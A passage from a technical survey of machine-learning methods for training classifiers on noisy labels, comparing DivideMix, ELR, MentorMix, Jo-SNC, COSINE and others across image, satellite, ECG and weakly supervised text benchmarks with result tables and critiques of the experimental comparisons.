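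|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELR+ | 77.5% | 72.4% | 58.2% | 76.5% |
| ELR+, best epoch | 77.6% | 73.6% | 60.8% | 77.5% |
| CARoL, best epoch | 79.7% | 77.9% | 66.0% | not tested |
| ChronoSelect | 79.7% | 75.2% | 58.8% | 76.3% |

CARoL's lead is largest at 80% noise, and it uses only one network for its predictions. In its experiments, the labels substituted as noise were always wrong, which makes the task slightly harder. But Sarfraz and colleagues trained for 350 epochs, versus 250 for ELR+, and tuned three settings for each noise rate on a small set of clean labels. On Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes and 45% asymmetric noise, CARoL's accuracy averaged 45.2% over the last ten epochs, compared with 26.2% for ordinary training.

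ChronoSelect's advantage over ELR+ is smaller than its paper suggests. Wang and colleagues' "ELR+" row lists 30.27% at 80% noise, which is the published result for plain ELR with the cyclic learning rate. Compared with the real ELR+, ChronoSelect scores 0.6 to 2.8 points higher under symmetric noise and slightly lower under asymmetric noise.

ChronoSelect's tests with instance-dependent noise are more informative, since the ELR paper has no such tests on CIFAR. At 40% noise on CIFAR-10, treating every label as clean gave 68.03% accuracy. Training only on the images sorted as clean gave 92.45%, adding the noisy group without its labels gave 93.29%, and adding the boundary cases gave 96.09%. Wang and colleagues did not run the same sorting with a single running average, so it is unclear how much the four-part record contributes. DISC, an earlier selection method, reached 95.94%.

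## DivideMix: separating suspect labels before regularising

ELR keeps every given label in the loss and offsets the wrong ones through the gradient. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) instead discards suspect labels before each epoch, identifying them by the size of the network's loss. It then applies mixup to all the images and, in most settings, a consistency loss to the images whose labels it discarded. SELF also discards labels, but it identifies suspect ones by comparing the labels with averaged predictions.

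### The forerunner: mixup with a model of the losses

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, had already combined mixup with sorting by loss. During early learning, mislabelled images have higher losses than correctly labelled ones, so the losses form two overlapping groups. After each epoch, they fit a mixture of two distributions to these losses. If f₁ and f₂ are the densities of the low-loss and high-loss groups, and m₁ and m₂ their shares of the data, the probability that a label with loss ℓ is right is

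u = m₁f₁(ℓ) / [m₁f₁(ℓ) + m₂f₂(ℓ)]

Each image's target becomes u·y + (1 − u)·z, where z is the class the network currently predicts. This is bootstrapping with a separate weight for every image. Mixup with α = 32 then blends the images and their targets. The correction starts only after 105 epochs. Such a long warm-up is possible because mixup slows memorisation.

### How DivideMix works

DivideMix trains two networks in six steps:

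1. Warm up both networks on all the labels with ordinary cross-entropy, for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 or 30 on CIFAR-100.
2. Before every later epoch, fit a mixture of two Gaussian distributions to each network's losses and compute u for every image. Keep the label if u is at least 0.5, and discard it otherwise.
3. Give each network the split made by the other.
4. Refine the labels that remain. The new target is u·y + (1 − u)·p, where p is the network's average prediction for two augmented copies of the image.
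5. Guess a target for each image without a label by averaging both networks' predictions for two augmented copies.
6. Blend every image with a random partner from either part, using mixup with α = 4. Train with cross-entropy where the larger share of the blend comes from a labelled image, and with w times the squared difference where it comes from an unlabelled one.

Steps 4 and 5 also sharpen the targets by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one. At test time, the method averages the two networks' predictions.

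The exchange in step 3 is meant to limit confirmation bias. If a network treats a wrong label as clean and trains on it, the loss on that label falls, so the network will treat it as clean again. The other network started from different weights and trained on different batches, so it may classify the label as suspect.

Refinement softens a wrong label but can't overturn it, because u is at least 0.5 for every label kept, so the given class retains at least half of the target. Suppose a cat labelled "dog" passes the sorting with u = 0.6, and the network gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%. The refined target is 64% "dog", and sharpening raises this to 76%.

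The squared difference is the consistency loss, because it pulls the prediction for each augmented copy towards an average over copies and networks. Li and colleagues chose the weight on this loss, w, from 0, 25, 50 and 150 using a small validation set. On CIFAR-10 they set w to zero for 20% symmetric and 40% asymmetric noise, which removed the separate consistency loss. In those runs, images without labels influenced training mainly as the smaller part of a blend. Another term keeps the average prediction close to uniform over the classes, which stops the network from assigning every image to one class.

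The network fits asymmetric noise quickly during warm-up and becomes overconfident, so most losses are close to zero and the mixture model cannot separate them. For this noise, Li and colleagues therefore penalise confident predictions during warm-up, which spreads the losses out.

### Results compared with mixup alone

The table shows test accuracy under symmetric noise, with replacement labels drawn from all classes. "Best" is the highest test accuracy of any epoch, and "final" is the average over the last ten epochs.

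| Dataset and share of labels randomised | Mixup, best | Mixup, final | DivideMix, best | DivideMix, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 95.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 87.1% | 77.6% | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 71.6% | 46.7% | 93.2% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 90% | 52.2% | 43.9% | 76.0% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 57.3% | 46.6% | 74.6% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 30.8% | 17.6% | 60.2% | 59.6% |

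At 20% noise on CIFAR-10, DivideMix's best accuracy is only half a point higher than mixup's. At 80% noise, the gap is 22 points on CIFAR-10 and 29 on CIFAR-100. The gap in final accuracy is even wider because DivideMix's accuracy barely drops late in training. However, mixup's final accuracy was unusually low in these runs. In the original 2017 test, mixup finished at 69.1% with 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels randomised, and using that result would halve DivideMix's lead in final accuracy.

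DivideMix's accuracy can depend heavily on how noise is defined. When Li and colleagues excluded the true class from the randomly drawn labels, accuracy at 80% noise fell from 93.2% to 79.8% on CIFAR-10. It barely changed on CIFAR-100, where a random label is rarely right by chance.

### What sorting, mixup and the second network contribute

DivideMix's own ablation doesn't test removing sorting or mixup, so the earlier system's results are more informative about both. The table gives those results for CIFAR-10 with 80% of the labels randomised.

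| Training method | Epochs | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 120 | 67.8% | 25.3% |
| Sorting alone | 120 | 71.7% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary training | 300 | 63.3% | 26.3% |
| Mixup alone | 300 | 71.6% | 46.7% |
| Mixup with the same weight for every image | 300 | not given | 74.6% |
| Mixup with sorting | 300 | 86.8% | 86.6% |

Sorting raised final accuracy by 39 points without mixup and by 40 points with it. Mixup raised final accuracy by 20 points without sorting and by 22 points with sorting, although the 22-point comparison also involves a longer training schedule. By this measure, sorting contributed about twice as much as mixup.

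Much of that gain doesn't depend on weighting images individually. In the fifth row, where every target was 80% given label and 20% prediction, final accuracy was 28 points higher than with mixup alone. Individual weights added the other 12. Without mixup, the same fixed weights gained only 0.4 points, so using predictions in the targets seems to require something else that limits memorisation.

DivideMix reached a final accuracy 6 points higher than this system on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise, and 12 points higher on CIFAR-100. Its ablation, also measured in final accuracy, shows where some of that gain comes from.

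| Version of DivideMix | CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | CIFAR-100, symmetric 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.9% | 92.1% | 59.6% |
| Two networks in training, one at test time | 92.4% | 91.4% | 57.6% |
| One network throughout | 92.2% | 90.6% | 56.3% |
| No label refinement | 92.7% | 86.3% | 58.2% |
| No augmentation | 91.8% | 88.4% | 58.0% |
| One network, with neither refinement nor shared guesses | 89.1% | 85.2% | 53.9% |

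The second network adds between 0.7 and 3.3 points of accuracy, but roughly half or more of this gain comes from averaging two predictions at test time, so exchanging splits matters less than one would expect from the method's design. Refinement hardly affects accuracy under symmetric noise on CIFAR-10 but adds 5.8 points under asymmetric noise, where more wrong labels are likely to be sorted as clean.

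### When wrong labels have higher losses

DivideMix assumes that labels with low losses are right. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (Gui, Wang and Tian, 2021) proves a condition under which this holds when noise depends only on the true class. The network that minimises the expected cross-entropy on such data predicts, for every cat, the proportions in which cats receive each label. If T(cat, cat) is the proportion of cats labelled "cat" and T(dog, cat) is the proportion of dogs labelled "cat", a cat with that label has a loss of −log T(cat, cat) and a dog with that label has a loss of −log T(dog, cat). The right label therefore has the lower loss if a larger proportion of cats than of dogs is labelled "cat".

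With 80% of labels redrawn from ten classes, the ideal probabilities are 0.28 for a correct label and 0.08 for a wrong one, giving losses of 1.27 and 2.53. A real network keeps the losses in this order as long as its probabilities are within 0.10 of the ideal ones, because the two ideal values differ by 0.20. A network that has memorised its training set no longer meets this condition, so the sorting has to begin before then.

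The proof only compares examples with the same given label. Suppose 40% of deer are labelled "horse", while 70% of frogs have wrong labels spread over the other nine classes. A deer labelled "horse" would have a loss of 0.92, but a correctly labelled frog would have a loss of 1.20. DivideMix fits one mixture to all classes together, so it could keep the wrong "horse" label and discard the correct "frog" label. In an experiment with 40% noise between similar CIFAR-10 classes, Gui and colleagues found that selecting examples class by class raised the share of selected examples with correct labels from 92.0% to 95.0%.

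They also relabelled 50% or 60% of each class as the next class, which violates the condition. Wrong labels could then have lower losses than right ones.

### Hard examples, rare classes and noise that follows the image

The ideal network in the proof treats all images of a class alike, but some images are harder than others for real networks to learn. *Manifold DivideMix* (2023) points out that correctly labelled examples of hard classes can have high losses, which biases the selection towards easy classes, especially early in training. The rare but correctly labelled images that Feldman wants a network to memorise may also be treated as mislabelled for the same reason.

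*Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) measured the accuracy lost by selecting easy examples. On CIFAR-10 with 25% noise, DivideMix's loss mixture chose a cleaner subset than two other selection rules, but training on that subset gave the lowest accuracy, 77.40% compared with 79.69% and 81.86%. The full DivideMix method reached 84.78%. It also uses the images whose labels it discards, which may explain why it avoids most of this loss in accuracy.

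Rare classes cause two problems. If the sizes of ten classes fall by a constant factor from 5,000 images to 500, and 40% of the labels are changed to a random wrong class, the smallest class keeps 300 right labels and receives about 890 wrong ones. *Robust Long-Tailed Learning under Label Noise* (2021) adds that networks learn large classes first and tend to misclassify images from small ones, so even the 300 right labels may have high losses.

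Wrong labels can also look right in a small class. *Identifying Hard Noise in Long-Tailed Sample Distribution* (Yi, Tang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a porcupine labelled "hedgehog". A network trained on few hedgehogs may rely on the spines, which both animals have.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Noise Learning with Intrinsically Long-Tailed Data*, tested DivideMix on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class was ten times the size of its smallest. With 40% symmetric noise, DivideMix reached 82.67% accuracy, compared with 85.53% for their own method, which sorts each class separately and can use distances between features instead of predictions. The gap was much wider with 40% asymmetric noise, at 69.35% compared with 80.57%. DivideMix's term encouraging uniform predictions may also have hurt its accuracy, because it assumes that classes are equally common.

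Gui and colleagues leave instance-dependent noise to future work. If annotators label most blurred trucks "automobile", the network can learn this mistake during warm-up as easily as it learns a true class. The wrong labels then have low losses, while a blurred truck with the right label looks suspect. A second network trained on the same labels would probably learn the same mistake, so exchanging splits offers little protection. *ProMix* (2022) found that the accuracy of most methods it compared dropped severely as instance-dependent noise approached 60%. *Instance-Dependent Noisy Label Learning via Graphical Modelling* (2022) extends DivideMix's loss with an explicit model of how each image's label arises.

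### A successor that also consults neighbours

DivideMix uses an image's loss to judge whether its label is correct. *XMix* (2026) adds evidence from the image's neighbours, which it finds using features learned without labels. At noise rates of 92% to 98%, this in some cases nearly doubled the number of correctly labelled images selected. At lower rates it helped less and sometimes selected more wrongly labelled images.

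Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, also use neighbours, and they treat images that belong to none of the classes separately. A web search for birds may return a photograph of a birdcage, for example, and no guessed label could be right for it. Their method, Jo-SNC, sorts the images into three groups:

- **Clean:** the Jensen–Shannon divergence between prediction and label is low enough for that class. An image also qualifies if its ten nearest neighbours all have the same given label and their average divergence is low enough.
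- **Mislabelled but within the classes:** the image fails both tests, but the network makes similar predictions for two augmented copies.
- **Outside all classes:** the image fails both tests, and the two predictions differ strongly.

Clean images keep their labels, slightly smoothed. Mislabelled images get targets from a mean teacher, with extra weight on the teacher's five or ten most probable classes. For images that belong to none of the classes, the network learns only to avoid predicting the class to which the teacher assigns the lowest probability. Three consistency terms compare the predictions for two copies of an image, the features of two copies, and the predictions for an image and its neighbours.

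To test this, Sun and colleagues treated 20 of CIFAR-100's classes as outside the task and gave their images labels from the other 80. They then corrupted some of the labels on images from those 80 classes.

| Corruption of the remaining labels | Ordinary training | Best competing method | Jo-SNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 29.37% | 67.00% | 67.81% |
| Symmetric, 50% | 13.87% | 59.08% | 61.78% |
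| Symmetric, 80% | 4.20% | 39.34% | 41.10% |
| Asymmetric, 40% | 22.25% | 61.23% | 62.57% |

On all 100 CIFAR classes with 80% symmetric noise, Jo-SNC reached 43.45% accuracy, compared with 35.23% for the next best method. That comparison did not include DivideMix, whose 60.2% is not comparable because it comes from an 18-layer network, while these tests used seven layers. On web photographs of aircraft, birds and cars, Jo-SNC averaged 87.10% and DivideMix 80.38%.

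Most of Jo-SNC's gain over training on the clean group alone came from its three consistency terms. At 50% symmetric noise, the clean group alone gave 56.11% accuracy. Adding both kinds of suspect image raised this to 56.75%, and adding the consistency terms raised it to 62.90%. Treating outside images separately helped more once those terms were in place, since leaving these images out of the full method lowered accuracy by 2.8 points.

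Replacing the separate thresholds for each class with a single Gaussian-mixture threshold, the kind DivideMix uses, lowered accuracy by 2.1 points under 50% symmetric noise and 3.3 points under 40% asymmetric noise. This fits Gui and colleagues' finding that losses are not comparable across classes.

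## Tests on labels collected from web pages and crowd workers

Most of the results so far come from labels that experimenters corrupted at random. Errors from web searches and human annotators usually depend on the image. If such errors cluster on similar images, pooling labels should work less well. The methods still help, and their gains are large on labels from crowd workers, but their gains on web labels are much smaller than on artificial noise.

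### Clothing1M

Clothing1M contains a million photographs from online shops, sorted into 14 classes. Its labels come from the text around each photograph, and an estimated 38.5% are wrong. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* compares several methods on it, all using a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.10% |
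| Symmetric cross-entropy | 71.02% |
| ELR | 72.87% |
| DivideMix | 74.76% |
| ELR+ | 74.81% |

On Clothing1M, ELR improved accuracy by 3.8 points over ordinary training. At 40% artificial noise, close to Clothing1M's noise rate, it gained 7 points on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, 10 on CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, and 31 on CIFAR-100 with asymmetric noise. Most Clothing1M images have no verified label, so it is hard to say how much the wrong labels lowered accuracy or how much of that loss ELR recovered.

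The comparison is also loose. Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues chose ELR's settings on a separate validation set but took most of the other figures from earlier papers, which trained and tuned their networks differently. Such differences can change accuracy considerably. When Liu and colleagues tested SelectMix on Clothing1M with an 18-layer network, ordinary training reached 62.08% at its best epoch, which is 7 points below the figure in the table and a larger gap than the whole gain from ELR+.

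### One network on WebVision

WebVision has 2.4 million images from Google and Flickr searches for the 1,000 ImageNet class names. About 20% of the labels are thought to be wrong. Most studies use mini WebVision, which keeps about 66,000 Google images from the first 50 classes. They report accuracy on the WebVision and ImageNet validation sets, which have clean labels.

| Method | Network | WebVision | ImageNet |
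|---|---|---|---|
| ELR | One Inception-ResNet | 76.26% | 68.71% |
| ELR+ | Two Inception-ResNets | 77.78% | 70.29% |
| DivideMix | Two Inception-ResNets | 77.32% | 75.20% |
| DivideMix | Two ResNet-50s | 76.32% | 74.42% |
| Cross-entropy | One ResNet-50 | 70.69% | 67.32% |
| Jensen–Shannon, no consistency term | One ResNet-50 | 74.56% | 70.36% |
| Jensen–Shannon with consistency term | One ResNet-50 | 77.99% | 74.33% |

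Englesson and Azizpour ran the experiments in the last three rows, giving each loss the same tuning budget and five runs. Their single network, trained with the consistency term but without mixup or sorting the labels, did about as well as DivideMix with two networks of the same type. It also matched ELR+ on WebVision and beat it by 4 points on ImageNet.

In the matched rows, the bounded loss raised accuracy on WebVision by 3.9 points over cross-entropy, and the consistency term added another 3.4. On ImageNet, the gains were 3.0 and 4.0 points. Consistency accounts for about half of the improvement, compared with less than a quarter under 60% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100. The term did not improve top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as right if the true class is among the five most probable. On ImageNet, top-5 accuracy was 90.60% without the term and 90.33% with it.

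### Web errors at controlled rates

Clothing1M and WebVision each have a single noise rate, known only approximately. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) built training sets with wrong labels from the web at ten chosen rates, from 0% to 80%. They started from Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 of the ImageNet classes, and Stanford Cars, which has 196 models of car. They collected images through Google image search and had three to five people check each label. The annotators judged 212,588 images and disagreed on 11%.

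Jiang and colleagues created the noise by replacing some of the original images in each class with web images that the search had wrongly assigned to that class. They also made sets with symmetric noise at the same rates, in which they kept the original images but changed some of the labels, always to a wrong class.

Jiang and colleagues also proposed MentorMix, which combines mixup with a preference for low-loss images:

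1. Compute the loss of every image in the batch. Trust an image if its loss is below a threshold that follows a chosen percentile of recent losses, such as the 80th.
2. Draw a partner for each image from the same batch, with each trusted image about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an untrusted one.
3. Draw λ as in mixup. A trusted image makes up the larger part of its blend, and an untrusted image the smaller part.
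4. At high noise rates, optionally apply a second weighting to the blends themselves.

If 80% of a batch is trusted, about 92% of the partners will be trusted images. A suspect label therefore stays in training, but it is usually blended with a label that is probably right and has the larger weight.

The table averages accuracy over all ten noise rates.

| Dataset and starting point | Noise | Ordinary training | Dropout | Mixup | MentorMix |
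|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | Symmetric | 58.3% | 59.3% | 60.7% | 70.9% |
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | Web | 64.9% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 67.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained | Symmetric | 82.3% | 82.8% | 81.7% | 84.2% |
| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained | Web | 81.6% | 81.8% | 82.4% | 83.3% |
| Stanford Cars, from scratch | Symmetric | 53.8% | 62.8% | 64.2% | 67.7% |
| Stanford Cars, from scratch | Web | 77.7% | 84.1% | 82.5% | 83.6% |
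| Stanford Cars, pretrained | Symmetric | 70.0% | 71.7% | 73.1% | 78.2% |
| Stanford Cars, pretrained | Web | 82.4% | 83.8% | 85.0% | 86.9% |

Mixup helped against web noise in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 4.8 points. In networks trained from scratch, its gain was about half as large as under symmetric noise. MentorMix's gain shrank by an even larger proportion. In networks trained from scratch on Mini-ImageNet, it was 12.6 points under symmetric noise and 2.1 under web noise. In networks trained from scratch on Stanford Cars with web noise, plain dropout did slightly better than MentorMix.

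Jiang and colleagues searched for the best settings of every method at every noise rate, which makes the comparison unusually even. However, the reported accuracies are higher than someone with only noisy labels could expect, because the settings and the epoch were chosen on the same clean validation images used to report accuracy. They also tried mixup only with α of 1 or more, but allowed α = 0.4 for MentorMix. Weaker mixing (a smaller α) suits clean data better, so this may have lowered mixup's accuracy at low noise rates.

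With training on the full WebVision dataset, MentorMix raised accuracy from 70.9% to 74.3% on WebVision's validation set and from 61.7% to 67.5% on ImageNet's. On Clothing1M it reached 74.3%, close to DivideMix and ELR+.

### Why web errors behave differently

Wrong labels from the web did less damage than symmetric noise when networks were trained from scratch, but they were harder to overcome. On Mini-ImageNet, ordinary training scored 6.6 points higher with web noise than with symmetric noise, while MentorMix scored 3.9 points lower.

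Part of the reason is probably that many of the wrong images belong to none of the classes. A network that memorises a birdcage as a bird need not misclassify any real bird, so the error does little harm. Detecting the error also helps little, since there is no correct label to recover. All 60,000 Mini-ImageNet images still show one of the 100 classes under 80% symmetric noise, whereas only about 10,000 of the 50,000 images under 80% web noise are known to show their labelled class.

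Jiang and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that mislabelled web images resemble correctly labelled ones in appearance or meaning. Learning from them may then teach the network something useful about the class.

Early stopping also helped less under web noise. Accuracy fell sharply after its peak under symmetric noise, especially at high noise rates, but the fall was much smaller under web noise and close to zero on Stanford Cars. Jiang and colleagues take this to suggest that networks may not learn the general patterns first when the errors come from the web. But a small fall could also mean that the network memorises these errors late, as usual, and loses little accuracy by doing so. Accuracy alone cannot show which explanation is right. This matters for ELR and DivideMix because both rely on early learning.

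A regulariser can add less to a pretrained network, because the network starts with features that already separate many classes. On Stanford Cars with symmetric noise, pretraining raised the average accuracy of ordinary training from 53.8% to 70.0%, a larger gain than MentorMix gave when training from scratch. Pretraining helped even more on Mini-ImageNet, but there the network had already seen the same classes with correct labels during pretraining. Among seven pretrained architectures, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also tended to do better after training on noisy labels, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.88 on the two web-noise datasets. The Clothing1M comparison also used pretrained networks, which may partly explain the small gains there.

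### Labels from crowd workers

The CIFAR-N datasets allow a closer comparison because each image has both a human label and a true one. For CIFAR-10N, *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* collected three labels per image from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. All three agreed on 60% of the images. About 18% of a single worker's labels are wrong, and a majority vote reduces this to 9%. A harder set, called "worst", uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one, so 40% of its labels are wrong. Building it requires the true labels, so no real project would have this set. CIFAR-100N has one label per image, and 40% of those labels are also wrong.

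The study trained 34-layer networks with the same procedure and batch size for every method.

| Labels | Share wrong | Ordinary training | ELR+ | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 0% | 92.92% | 95.39% | 95.37% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9% | 87.77% | 94.83% | 95.01% |
| CIFAR-10N, first worker | 17% | 85.02% | 94.43% | 95.16% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40% | 77.69% | 91.09% | 92.56% |
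| CIFAR-100, true labels | 0% | 76.70% | 78.57% | 76.94% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40% | 55.50% | 66.72% | 71.13% |

DivideMix was 15 points more accurate than ordinary training on the "worst" labels and 16 points more accurate on CIFAR-100N. About 2.5 points of the first gain probably had nothing to do with label noise, since DivideMix also did better with the true labels. With one worker's labels, it was 7 points more accurate than ordinary training on the majority vote of three, so using DivideMix improved accuracy more than collecting two extra labels per image.

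To compare human and artificial errors at equal rates, the study also generated noise with the same transition matrix as the human labels. Each class then had the same proportions of wrong labels, but they were assigned to random images. On the "worst" set, ordinary training was 9.0 points less accurate with human errors than with artificial ones. DivideMix was only 0.3 points less accurate, and ELR was 1.6 points more accurate. DivideMix's advantage over ordinary training was about 6 points under artificial noise and 15 under human noise. On CIFAR-100N, accuracy under the two kinds of noise differed by about one point or less for all three methods.

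The human errors depended on the image. The study grouped similar images within each class and found that the proportions of wrong labels varied between groups far more than would be expected by chance. Ordinary networks also more readily became highly confident in wrong predictions when trained on human labels. The study attributes this to annotators making mistakes on ambiguous images.

ELR and DivideMix performed better than the warnings about instance-dependent noise would suggest, probably because the right label was usually still the most common one. Even the frequent confusion between trucks and automobiles affected only about 25% to 30% of those images. Some classes in CIFAR-100N are exceptions, such as pine trees, shrews and streetcars, which workers gave one wrong label more often than the right one. Pooling labels within those classes would reinforce the mistake. Other "errors"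 are arguably correct, as when a photograph of a man holding a flatfish has the true label "flatfish" and the human label "man".

The ordinary network's 77.69% on the "worst" set is probably a best-epoch figure. In the SelectMix experiments, an 18-layer network trained on the same labels reached 77.24% at its best epoch and ended at 62.45%. The gains from ELR+ and DivideMix would be larger when compared with a network trained to the end.

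### Mixup on natural errors

Liu and colleagues also trained networks with plain mixup on data with natural label errors, under the same conditions as ordinary training. They chose the best epoch by test accuracy, so the final-epoch figures are the fairer comparison.

| Dataset | Ordinary, best | Ordinary, final | Mixup, best | Mixup, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, first worker | 86.14% | 82.45% | 91.11% | 87.36% |
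| CIFAR-10N, worst | 77.24% | 62.45% | 82.44% | 68.25% |
| CIFAR-100N | 46.30% | 42.12% | 51.42% | 50.16% |
| Clothing1M | 62.08% | 58.55% | 67.53% | 64.22% |

Mixup raised final accuracy by 5 to 8 points, slightly more than the 4.6 points it gained on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. But on three of the four datasets it hardly changed the drop in accuracy late in training. On the "worst" labels, accuracy dropped 14.8 points without mixup and 14.2 with it. The drop shrank clearly only on CIFAR-100N, from 4.2 points to 1.3. Mixup therefore seems to have helped here mostly by improving learning in general, and only a little by preventing late memorisation.

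SelectMix, which also uses predicted labels, ended at 90.21% on the "worst" set. On Clothing1M it ended at 68.72%, only 4.5 points above plain mixup.

### Satellite images with several labels

A satellite image can show forest, water and buildings at once, so its label is a list of classes. The list can wrongly include a class that is absent or omit one that is present. Burgert, Henkel and Demir (2026), in *Noise-Adaptive Regularization for Robust Multi-Label Remote Sensing Image Classification*, adapted ELR to such lists by applying its regularisation term to each class separately. Their own method, NAR, adds a rule that keeps an entry if it agrees with the network's prediction, ignores it if the prediction is uncertain, and reverses it if a confident prediction contradicts it.

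These methods were tested on artificial noise and on BigEarthNet-V2, a large dataset with natural errors from automated labelling. The score is mean average precision, which measures how well the network ranks images that contain a class above images that do not. The artificial-noise results in the table are for UCMerced, a set of aerial photographs, with both kinds of error combined at the stated rate.

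| Method | UCMerced, 10% noise | UCMerced, 40% noise | BigEarthNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.87% | 66.46% | 67.47% |
| ELR | 89.19% | 69.83% | 68.58% |
| BalanceMix | 87.74% | 69.06% | 66.21% |
| NAR with ELR | 91.77% | 81.15% | 69.08% |

ELR gained 1.1 points on the natural errors, close to its gain at 10% artificial noise. NAR's gain was 1.6 points on the natural errors, down from 14.7 at 40% artificial noise. Burgert and colleagues attribute the smaller differences to a low rate of natural errors. If the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels, the scores would also understate the benefit of ignoring those errors.

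BalanceMix, which blends images and also corrects labels, did worse than ordinary training on BigEarthNet-V2. Burgert and colleagues conclude that blending does not suit satellite images, but BalanceMix differs from ordinary training in too many ways to show this for mixup alone. They tuned every method on BigEarthNet-V2 and chose networks by validation performance, but do not say whether the validation labels were clean.

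### Heart traces on which clinicians disagree

Expert annotators also disagree. Rahmani, Hashemi and Etemad (2025), in *Investigating ECG Diagnosis with Ambiguous Labels using Partial Label Learning*, used 827 heart traces, each read by six clinicians with different levels of experience. The clinicians disagreed on 12.6% of the traces. For each trace, the researchers trained networks on every diagnosis that any clinician had given, rather than choosing one. One senior cardiologist's reading counted as the truth and was always among these diagnoses, so the task was easier than learning from a single label that may be wrong.

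One of the nine methods that Rahmani and colleagues tested uses consistency regularisation. It lowers the probability of diagnoses that no clinician gave, and trains the network to make similar predictions for copies of a trace with random noise added. When they added false candidates to half the training traces in two larger datasets, this method beat ordinary training in eight of nine settings. On the real disagreements it did worse than ordinary training, with an F1 score of 0.593 compared with 0.709. The best method, which simply rewards the network for placing probability on any of the candidates, scored 0.779.

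The result is weak evidence against consistency. Only about 165 traces were left for testing, and ordinary training varied so much over its three runs that the difference is about 1.4 standard errors. Neither network detected atrial fibrillation better than chance. The traces were altered only by adding noise, and Englesson and Azizpour's experiments on images suggest that consistency needs stronger alterations. Rahmani and colleagues kept each method's original settings as far as possible and describe only a training set and a test set, so the consistency method may not have been tuned for such a small dataset.

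## Tests on text labelled by rules or by weaker models

When crowd workers label images, they rarely all make the same mistake, so the right label usually remains the most common one among similar images. A hand-written rule or a small model, however, repeats its mistake on every text of the same kind. A network can learn such a mistake as a pattern without memorising any single label, so a method that only slows memorisation prevents fewer errors.

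### How rules vote on a text

A rule checks a text for a word or phrase and either votes for a class or abstains. One rule for IMDb film reviews votes "positive" if the review contains "beautiful", "handsome" or "talented", and another votes "negative" if it contains "than this" or "than the movie". The most common vote becomes the label, and a review that no rule matches stays unlabelled.

A third IMDb rule labels a review "positive" when a word such as "would" or "definitely" comes before "recommend", so it also labels every review containing "I would not recommend it" as positive. Adding more rules helps only if they fail on different texts. If three rules each err independently on 20% of texts, their majority vote is wrong on 10.4%, but it is still wrong on 20% if all three ignore negation and fail on the same texts.

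A network that has learned to rely on the word "recommend" repeats the labelling rule's errors even on reviews outside its training set, so these errors aren't strictly memorised.

### The WRENCH benchmark

*WRENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) collects 22 datasets together with their rules, 14 for classification and eight for tagging the words in a sentence. It compares 83 methods on the classification datasets. Most of these methods merge the rules' votes and then train a network on the result. The table shows six of the text datasets. The figures for the rules themselves come from *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023).

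| Dataset | Number of rules | Texts matched by a rule | Accuracy of the majority vote | Best method trained on rule labels | Trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 9 | 69% | 81.23% | 88.20% | 91.39% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 5 | 88% | 73.86% | 88.86% | 93.25% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 8 | 83% | 73.31% | 95.45% | 97.13% |
| TREC (question types) | 68 | 95% | 62.58% | 82.36% | 96.68% |
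| SemEval (relations between words) | 164 | 100% | 77.33% | 88.77% | 95.43% |
| ChemProt (chemicals and proteins) | 26 | 86% | 55.12% | 61.56% | 89.76% |

In all six cases, a network trained on labels from rules became more accurate than the rules themselves. The best method closed 93% of the accuracy gap between the rules and training on true labels on Yelp, but only 19% on ChemProt. Picking the best of 83 methods by test accuracy also inflates these results.

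A network trained on labels produced by rules can score lower than the rules themselves. On restaurant queries, where the rules matched few words, their majority vote had an F1 score of 48.71%. The language model BERT scored 42.95% after training on those votes and 78.85% after training on true labels.

The benchmark can also generate rules automatically, so Zhang and colleagues could vary how the rules' errors were related. Many methods of merging votes assume that rules err independently of one another once the true class is fixed. All the merging methods did about equally well with the most accurate rules. Their performance differed greatly when the rules' votes were strongly correlated, or when a rule's accuracy varied widely between groups of similar texts.

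### Self-training on rule labels

On nine of the ten text classification datasets in WRENCH, the best method included COSINE. Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Language Model with Weak Supervision*, designed it for language models such as RoBERTa, which has 125 million weights in the version they used. It works in five steps:

1. Train the model on the rule labels and stop very early.
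2. Predict the class of every text, including those no rule matched. Square the probabilities, divide each by its class's total in the batch, and rescale them to sum to one. These are the new targets.
3. Drop the texts with uncertain targets, and give the others more weight the more certain their targets are.
4. Train on these targets. One extra term pulls together the features of texts with the same predicted class and pushes other pairs apart, and another discourages overconfidence.
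5. Recompute the targets every 15 to 250 training steps, depending on the dataset.

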